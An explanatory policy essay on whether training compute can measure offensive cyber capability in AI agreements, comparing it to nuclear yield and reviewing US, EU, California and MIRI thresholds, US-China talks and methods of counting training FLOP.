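# Training compute as a measure of offensive cyber capability in AI agreements

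## What training compute is, and what a yield measure has to do

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making an AI model. Since 2023 regulators have used it to identify the few models that might do large-scale harm, and the European Union's AI Act and a US executive order, since revoked, each set a compute threshold. It is also the measure usually proposed for agreements between states. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as a test case a pact under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and prohibit runs of that size that were undeclared or unmonitored.

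A pact aimed at models that can attack computer networks would also have to assume that the computation used to train a model is a fair guide to the damage it can do to those networks. Nuclear arms control had a similar measure that mostly worked, the explosive yield of a bomb. Comparing the two requires some understanding of how developers make a model and what an attack on a network involves.

### How developers make a language model

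A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. At the start the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over trillions of words of text. At each step the computer compares the prediction with the word that follows, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Researchers call the average error the loss. By the end of pre-training, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of what people have written about computer security, because all of these help to predict text.

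After pre-training, a model can continue a document but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers make it usable by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and setting it tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass tests. Practice on checkable tasks has produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it also teaches models to use tools such as a command line.

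Post-training can improve a model substantially with little compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that fine-tuning, the most common form of post-training, usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They estimate that post-training methods can produce gains equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. These figures predate the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and developers have since devoted a larger share of their compute to post-training.

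Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In Heim and Koessler's worked example, Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running for a week at that speed does 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

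Three sizes of training run come up often in rules and proposals. The times below assume that chips run at their full rated speed, which they never reach in real training. The costs use Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental price, scaled down for the smallest size. They cover only the computing for the final run, not staff or experiments. The model sizes are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models.

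| Training compute | Time on 1,000 A100 chips | Computing cost, 2024 prices | A model above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 days | $70,000 | Smallest Llama 3 model (7.2 × 10^23) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 year | $7 million | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 years | $70 million | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) |

The dollar figures are on the low side. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

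The largest runs have since grown again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures that put training compute at 1.8 × 10^19 operations for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a GPT-6 Astra run as the company's first on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

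People expect such a count to be informative because of scaling laws. When developers train a series of increasingly large models with the same algorithms and the same kind of data, the loss, a measure of prediction error, falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. The usual form is L = E + a/C^b, where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above E, so a developer can forecast the loss of a large run from a few small ones. This forecast does not extend directly to what the model can do. The constants also apply only to one combination of algorithms and data, so changing either shifts the curve.

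### What an attack on a network takes

A model's offensive cyber capability covers roughly three kinds of work. The first is finding flaws, either by reading a program's code or by giving it odd inputs until it does something its developers didn't intend. The second is turning a flaw into an exploit, a working attack that makes the program run the attacker's commands. Many flaws never become exploits, because crashing a program is much easier than controlling it. The third is carrying an attack through a network. After getting into one machine, the attacker has to learn what else is there, steal passwords, move between computers without setting off alarms, and reach whatever is worth stealing or breaking. A model may be strong at one kind of work and weak at another, and an operation that needs all three stops at the first step the model can't do.

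Even if someone did measure all that skill, the harm would still depend on the target. An exploit works only against particular versions of particular software. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which spread through a single flaw in Windows, locked hospital staff in England out of their computers, but it could not use that flaw against machines with the patch Microsoft had issued two months earlier. The same intrusion may disrupt a firm with good backups for an afternoon and put another firm out of business. An exploit also tends to become less useful as attackers use it, since defenders who spot it can fix the flaw everywhere. And a model is software, so an attacker with more computers can run more copies of it at once.

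A bomb's effect also depends on its target, since a concrete bunker survives a blast that flattens a wooden house. But engineers can calculate the pressure of the blast wave at a given distance without knowing what stands there, and then look up what pressure the building withstands. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for cyber attacks, one that could be calculated for a model without knowing the network and then compared with what each network withstands. Heim and Koessler make the same point about AI risk in general, which depends on factors outside the model: who wants to misuse it, whether the technology helps defenders more than attackers, and how well a society copes with failures.

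### What the kiloton did for the 1974 treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. It did not restrict existing arsenals. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history from the Federation of American Scientists, both countries had conducted many larger tests in the 1960s, and the treaty limited the explosive force of new warheads because neither country could test larger ones.

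The number was a political choice, not the result of a calculation. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), one of the negotiators recalls that the delegation left the figure to the two countries' leaders and expected them to settle on something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. A one-megaton limit would have been hard to defend before the rest of the world. But because yield is measured on a physical scale, any limit they chose would have had a definite meaning.

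Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a fixed law relates it to how far the blast reaches. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the US government's handbook, gives the law as d/d₁ = W^(1/3). Here W is the yield in kilotons, d₁ is the distance at which a one-kiloton explosion produces a given blast pressure, and d is the distance at which the larger explosion produces the same pressure, with the height of the burst scaled to match. The cube root of 150 is about 5.3, so the blast from a 150-kiloton bomb reaches a little over five times as far as the blast from a one-kiloton bomb. Doubling the distance takes eight times the yield. Terrain and weather change the result, and the handbook treats them as corrections to the law.

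Outsiders could also estimate yield, though roughly. Seismologists estimate an underground explosion's yield by comparing the size of its seismic waves with those from explosions of known yield. For this comparison, American experts relied largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site absorbs much of the signal. The old, cold rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were until analysts corrected for the difference. The treaty therefore required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of some tests for calibration.

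Even with corrections, the uncertainty was usually estimated at a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lay between half and double the best estimate 95% of the time. Critics thought this was a fatal flaw. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complains that a test at the legal limit could register as 300 kilotons. The same uncertainty means that a 300-kiloton test could pass as legal.

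The objection has some force, but less than it seems to. A cheat cannot know in advance whether a test's yield will be overestimated or underestimated, and each further test above the limit makes it more likely that at least one will measure clearly over it. Doubling the permitted yield also gains a cheat little, because under the cube-root law the bomb reaches only 26% farther. The two governments allowed for error by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The treaty came into force only in December 1990, after new protocols had added on-site inspection for tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and direct measurement of the shock wave in the surrounding rock for those above 50 kilotons.

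### Three tests for a substitute

The history suggests three questions to ask of any number meant to do for AI models what the kiloton did for bombs. Can the parties count it? Does it track effect? Does that relationship hold over time?

Training compute is relatively easy to count. A developer can calculate the total before a run begins from the planned size of the model and the amount of training data. Heim and Koessler note that the companies that rent out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model's design or its data. Counting is harder for outsiders who get no help from either. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the compute of some models from their scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2.

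This result is weaker than the seismologists' factor of two, although the numbers are similar. Their factor was an outer bound on the error in 95 cases out of 100, whereas 2.2 is the typical error, and the interval around it runs up to 5. The method also assumes that performance reflects compute, so its output cannot be evidence that compute predicts performance. Seismic estimates don't have this problem, because the explosion itself produces the seismic wave, whatever the bomb was meant to destroy.

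Training compute is harder to relate to effect than yield is, because it depends on a chain of looser relations instead of one law. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Only the first of these links is nearly as regular as the cube-root law for yield. Capabilities sometimes jump while loss declines smoothly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones before improving again. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk but still favour it as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. For cyber attacks, the link from capability to harm is even looser, for the reasons that WannaCry illustrates. Compute might plausibly track the model's skill, but how well it does so has to be measured.

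The comparison fails most clearly over time. An explosion of 150 kilotons did the same thing to its surroundings in 1990 as in 1974, and the negotiators who rewrote the treaty's verification rules had no reason to change the limit. Better missile guidance did make small warheads more useful, because a missile that lands twice as close to a bunker needs, by the cube-root law, only an eighth of the yield to crush it. But better guidance did not change the blast from a given bomb. With AI, progress changes how much capability a given amount of training compute produces, and the measure depends on that relation.

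When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP was nearly five times its training compute. By autumn 2026, 10^26 FLOP was little more than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. As chips improve for the same money, more developers can afford a 10^26 FLOP run.

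Algorithms, data and post-training improve over time, so a developer who uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model in 2026 gets a more capable model than the same amount of compute would have produced in 2023.

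## Deciding what the threshold is for

How much this drift matters depends on what happens when a developer crosses the threshold. A compute threshold can be a cap, which prohibits any training run above it. It can create a duty to declare, under which developers may train larger models but must announce the run and let someone monitor it. Or it can trigger testing, so that evaluators examine every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities and the results decide what happens next. A number that suits one of these purposes may be useless for another, so negotiators need to agree on the purpose before they debate the number.

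### How much error each job tolerates

Any training compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

A cap on training compute keeps harmless models above the line from being built, so the world loses whatever good they would have done, including finding flaws for defenders to fix. Nobody discovers this mistake, because there is no model to test. The cap also allows dangerous models below the line. Both mistakes are serious, so a cap needs training compute to track danger closely.

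A threshold that triggers testing can be less precise. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer faces an evaluation and some delay. A dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious error, because nobody examines it. Those who set the threshold can therefore put it low and accept many false alarms, provided that the dangerous models lie above it.

A test can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger than a cap, because it costs less when the model is harmless. Let p be the chance that a model of a given size is dangerous, H the harm that the rule prevents if it is, and C the cost of applying the rule if it isn't. Applying the rule is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H). As a rough illustration, suppose H is $10 billion. If capping a harmless model loses $1 billion of benefits, the cap pays off only at sizes where more than about 9% of models are dangerous.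 If a test costs $10 million, testing pays off wherever more than about 0.1% are.

This calculation slightly overstates the value of testing, since it assumes that the test finds the danger and that someone then acts. If tests caught only half of the dangerous models, the break-even figure would double to 0.2%, which is still tiny. Timing is a more serious problem. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.) By then, a thief might already have copied a model that can attack networks.

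Rival states also face a problem that a domestic regulator doesn't, because a government may welcome the discovery that its own model is very good at hacking. A treaty that requires testing above a compute threshold therefore does little unless the parties have agreed what happens after a bad result and how the other side will be told.

A declaration duty exists to prevent surprise, so its threshold has to track the scale of an effort more than the danger of the result. Training compute measures scale fairly directly. But false alarms do more harm than creating extra paperwork. Daley warns that monitoring could show a rival how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. A lower threshold exposes more training runs to that scrutiny.

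### The US order's definition of a cyber-capable model

One government has already written a compute threshold for cyber capability into a legal text. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and section 4.2(c)(iii), printed in the Federal Register (2023), defines a model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". A model met the definition if both of these conditions held:

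- It required more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- Its developer trained it on a cluster of machines in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

The cluster condition narrows the order's definition a great deal, though people who cite the order usually mention only the 10^26 operations. At the A100's rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, a capacity of 10^20 operations a second takes about 320,000 chips. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A developer with a tenth as many chips could reach the same total in about four months, but the definition, read literally, would not have covered the resulting model.

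It also would not have covered a model trained across several sites. Harned raises this gap in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* and points to research at Google and elsewhere on spreading a training run across machines in different locations. The cluster condition has no obvious connection with hacking, since training a model at two sites instead of one does not make it worse at writing exploits.

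Such a loose definition is easier to defend because little depended on it. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a model that met the definition, but it did not prohibit any training. Each report would have had to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information. The definition also applied only until the Secretary set better technical conditions, which the Secretary could then revise as necessary.

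A separate part of section 4.2 applied to developers. It used the same 10^26 threshold without the cluster condition, and a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft. They also had to hand over results from red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include any results they had on the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them.

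That second duty is the better template for a cyber agreement because it paired the compute figure with evidence about hacking. Under the cloud rule, the government would have learned who the customer was and that the training run was large, but not what the model could do.

President Trump revoked the order, including its definition, on 20 January 2025. The order's cyber clause had relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015, which a 2026 notice in the Federal Register extends for another year from April. American policy has since moved towards testing models directly. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an executive order of June 2026 began to build a classified evaluation process focused on cyber capability, but the process is voluntary and still incomplete.

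### The thresholds in European and state law

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents.

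The Act's threshold triggers testing, and the Act has a remedy for each kind of mistake. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark scores. Harned notes that the Commission can also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Because these corrections are available, the threshold can be less precise than a cap would need to be.

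California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. It borrowed the executive order's figures for clusters too, though Harned points out that it dropped the requirement for a single data centre. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models below the threshold might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

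Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It too defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which uses the same 10^26 figure.

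None of these laws limits the size of model a developer may train. A treaty that capped training compute could use their thresholds and definitions, but the laws are not a precedent for a cap.

### A cap and a warning system

MIRI has drafted a cap on the size of training runs, to be adopted by a group of states led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The members would check compliance closely because they would not trust one another. The cap is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. In explaining its thresholds, MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (the successor to the A100) would need 730 days to do 10^24 operations. The other times below are scaled from that figure.

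| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No declaration | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declaration, advance approval and monitoring; the governing body can pause the run | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Over 2 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | Over 73 days |

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below the frontier. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars by MIRI's estimate, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly a thousand times as much compute. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about four times the cap.

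MIRI chose such a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. Setting the cap this low is one coherent way to use a poor measure of danger. The dangerous models almost certainly lie above the cap, but the parties also give up a great many harmless ones. To reduce that loss, the draft invites exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. It also restricts research into better algorithms, so that models trained with 10^24 FLOP do not become ever more capable.

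But a low cap is harder to police. MIRI concedes that 100,000 chips doing a 10^26 FLOP run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips doing a 10^24 FLOP run, and that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. The monitoring line at 10^22 FLOP involves a different compromise, because it has to be high enough that hobbyists do not cross it by accident.

MIRI also accepts that the right threshold depends on what one is trying to prevent. Someone worried about job losses might want no model ever to be better than today's, while MIRI would in principle allow progress up to some unknown danger point. For an agreement on offensive cyber capability, one provision of the draft is a serious weakness. It lets people keep using any model that existed before the agreement, whatever its size, and give it up to 10^23 FLOP of further post-training. That may be tolerable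 if today's models are far from superintelligence, but any that can already break into networks would remain in use, and their owners could lawfully train them to do it better.

Daley's *Proving the Negative* describes a less ambitious pact between the United States and China. Both could continue to develop AI, and each would get advance warning of what the other was training. Daley calls this weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, because it makes surprises less harmful.

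National law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare narrowly defined extracts from those records with inventories of chips and other evidence. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for managed access to a site. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

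Fast detection matters more to this design than to most. A regime that detects an undeclared run only after someone has trained and copied the model gives the other side, as Daley puts it, information but no warning. The records therefore have to arrive while the run is under way.

Daley gives no figure for the threshold and treats training compute only as a warning indicator, which the parties would have to adapt as the technology changed. This makes the pact easier to defend than a cap, because neither side loses much if a declared run produces a model that is poor at hacking. But the pact also requires both governments to believe that a lead in AI will be temporary, which no choice of threshold can ensure. A state that expects its lead to be lasting and decisive has little reason to give its rival advance notice.

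### The argument over using compute at all

The case for compute is largely that developers know it before training starts and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler make both points in *Training Compute Thresholds* and also argue that compute is quantifiable. The obvious alternatives lack at least one of these advantages. A model's score on a hacking test is a much more direct measure of offensive capability, but nobody has it until the model exists. The number of users is known only after release, and one capable attacker can do a great deal of damage alone.

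Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so students and small firms fall below a high threshold without needing a special exemption. MIRI relies on much the same reasons, although it wants a far stricter rule than Heim and Koessler do.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold like those in the US order or the EU Act is likely to miss much of the risk. Small models often outperform larger ones released a year or so earlier. Hooker cites the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which beat Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with more than 20 times as many parameters. Developers can also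 improve a model after pre-training, or let it work longer on each problem, without adding much to the training compute.

Hooker also observed that no model in use at the time had reached the American threshold of 10^26. The order was therefore based on a guess about future models and did not address existing harms. This criticism is weaker for offensive cyber capability than it might be elsewhere, since an agreement made only after the harm appeared would come too late to prevent it. But with no model at that level, whoever picked 10^26 had no observed case of a dangerous model to base the figure on.

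Defenders of compute mostly accept these facts. Heim and Koessler reply that compute need only serve as a first filter. They argue that regulators should not rely on it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take, and that evaluations should inform that decision.

This is a good answer for a testing trigger and a reasonable one for a declaration duty. It doesn't support a cap, because a cap imposes the most drastic precaution available based on compute alone, which Heim and Koessler advise against. MIRI therefore needs a separate argument for a cap, which is that a mistake about superintelligence could be impossible to reverse. It is far less clear that a mistake about a hacking model would be as hard to reverse. Defenders can patch software and rebuild networks, though at great expense, and have done so after serious attacks.

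The reply doesn't fully answer Hooker's objection. A filter can pass on any number of harmless models, but it fails if dangerous ones fall below the threshold, and better algorithms make that more likely. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether governments can agree on amendments fast enough to keep up with changes in the relation between compute and cyber capability. If they can, the filter works; otherwise, Hooker is right about the filter as well as the cap.

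### What the United States and China have agreed

*What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) describes a Nikkei report that curbing AI-directed cyber attacks was at the top of the American agenda before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, while Beijing wanted to reopen the question of export controls on advanced chips. Reuters reported an American proposal that AI labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information to stop AI-linked attacks before they spread. Both reports relied on anonymous sources. A scheme like the one Reuters described would help defenders, but it would not limit what anyone may train.

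Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "super intelligence," while the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

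Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other) rather than arms control. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

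Of the three jobs, the talks have come closest to addressing testing. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. But exchanging methods would not oblige either government to test a particular model or share the result.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how this will work. It is unclear whether a hacking operation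 would count as a major military action. Either way, the understanding would govern how states use a model, regardless of the model's size or skill.

The announced terms do not limit training compute or offensive cyber capability. Neither ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), on the September summit, nor AsiaOne's account of the November meeting mentions a compute threshold. Bessent's other remarks suggest why one would be hard to get. He called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. This is the outlook of the side in the lead, which, on Daley's reasoning, has the least to gain from advance declarations.

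The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and does not expect it to end in a single arms-control treaty. It also sees a practical obstacle to any joint testing regime, because Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models and several agencies in Washington are competing for the role.

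## Counting the operations that went into a model

A cap, a declaration duty and a testing trigger all depend on a total that two parties who distrust each other would calculate in the same way. A developer can estimate this total from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act accept either method. Developers must write down their assumptions, and the estimate must, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30%.

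### Counting from the model

For a standard language model, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed model that processed the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

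The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The formula leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others around it. These add little for a large model reading short passages, but they grow with the length of the passage.

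Training compute depends on both parameters and data, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to it. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A third has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so the calculation should count only the parameters active on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the calculation is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would move the model from a third of the EU threshold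 to six times the threshold. The Commission offers the short formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token, so an agreement should specify active parameters for other models.

### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the rated speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, which is the average fraction of that speed the chips achieved. Utilisation is always below 1 because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and machines break down.

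MIRI's figure of two years for 16 H100 chips to do 10^24 operations is correct only if the chips run at full speed throughout. Each chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them do 1.6 × 10^16 a second and would take 62.5 million seconds, or about two years. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission uses in its examples, the run takes four years, and at 30% it takes more than six and a half. A small hidden cluster is therefore less of a threat to MIRI's cap than the two-year figure suggests.

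A chip's rated speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision, so an inspector who used the 16-bit rating for an 8-bit run could count only about half the operations. Comparing different makes of chip is harder still. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that ratings are theoretical ceilings and compare poorly across designs.

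The two methods should agree, and a gap between them is worth investigating. The Commission's last example is a language model with about a billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. For the first formula to give the same answer, the model would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens, three times the largest amount in any of the other examples. More probably, the chips ran well below 50% utilisation or spent many of those hours on something besides ordinary training. The Commission used the chip figure without comment, but a treaty inspector should ask for the inputs to both methods so that the two results can be compared.

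### What belongs in the total

Neither formula specifies which operations to count. Training a model now includes a good deal of computing that doesn't directly adjust the model's parameters, and laws differ on how much of it to count. The table compares the Commission's guidelines for the 10^25 threshold with the definition in California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

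| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | No | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | Not mentioned |
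| Evaluations and red-team tests | No | Not mentioned |

(Reinforcement learning is training by reward, including the practice on checkable tasks that produces reasoning models.)

Synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, can take a lot of compute to generate. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls phi-4 an extreme case. The EU counts this compute, but President Biden's executive order did not. A US export rule of January 2025, which controlled the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, was closer to the order. It counted fine-tuning but not the collection and curation of training data, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That rule is now defunct, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

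The difference can decide whether a threshold applies. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training is below the European threshold, but if its developer used another 25% to generate private synthetic data, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

Discarded samples can make the difference far larger. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six because it also involves working back from the model's error. If the generating model is as large as the one in training, each token kept therefore takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and another 6 to train on. A rule that ignored generation would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute used on that data. The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement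 learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and may learn from only a few, so an agreement should explicitly count every attempt.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposes removing the European duty to track compute for synthetic data, on the grounds that developers rarely put an entire synthetic dataset into the final training mix. Counting discarded samples removes much of that difficulty, because the developer then needs only a record of what the generating model produced. The objection is stronger where one dataset is used to train several models. In that case, the parties could count the full amount of compute toward each model, which overstates the total but prevents a developer from dividing it among so many models that little counts toward any one of them.

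The exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data is more troubling in a treaty. The Commission exempts this data because it may be impossible to tell apart from the rest of the public internet. But a state could keep its declared total low by generating the data itself, publishing it somewhere obscure and then training on it.

Reward models score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the quality of the scores limits what the trained model can learn. Building one may involve generating and judging millions of answers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited a good verifier and reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The guidelines leave reward models out of the count, which omits something that clearly improves the result, though it is convenient because one reward model can serve many training runs.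 They also leave out the compute that trained a teacher model, which matters a great deal for small models.

Whether failed runs should count depends on the purpose of the threshold. The Commission excludes work that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. By that logic, an abandoned run counts only if someone uses its parameters again, for example to start a new run. This makes sense for a rule about how capable one model is. For a declaration duty, however, a failed run of 10^26 FLOP is as important as a successful one, because both show the scale of a rival's effort.

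Excluding evaluations is easier to defend, because a developer near the threshold would have a reason to run fewer safety tests if those tests counted towards the total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear counting rules create loopholes, but they also want accounting standards that don't discourage responsible risk management.

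The Commission also makes a smaller exclusion, for recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole prediction step would raise the work from six operations per parameter to eight, a third more, without improving the model. Inspectors who measure what the chips did would have to subtract the repeated operations, or they would accuse an honest developer of under-reporting.

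### Why one operation is not worth another

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning added too little compute to matter (about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that regulators could not practically re-measure a model every time somebody fine-tuned it. Reasoning models have undermined the second argument and shown that compute used after pre-training can add far more capability per operation.

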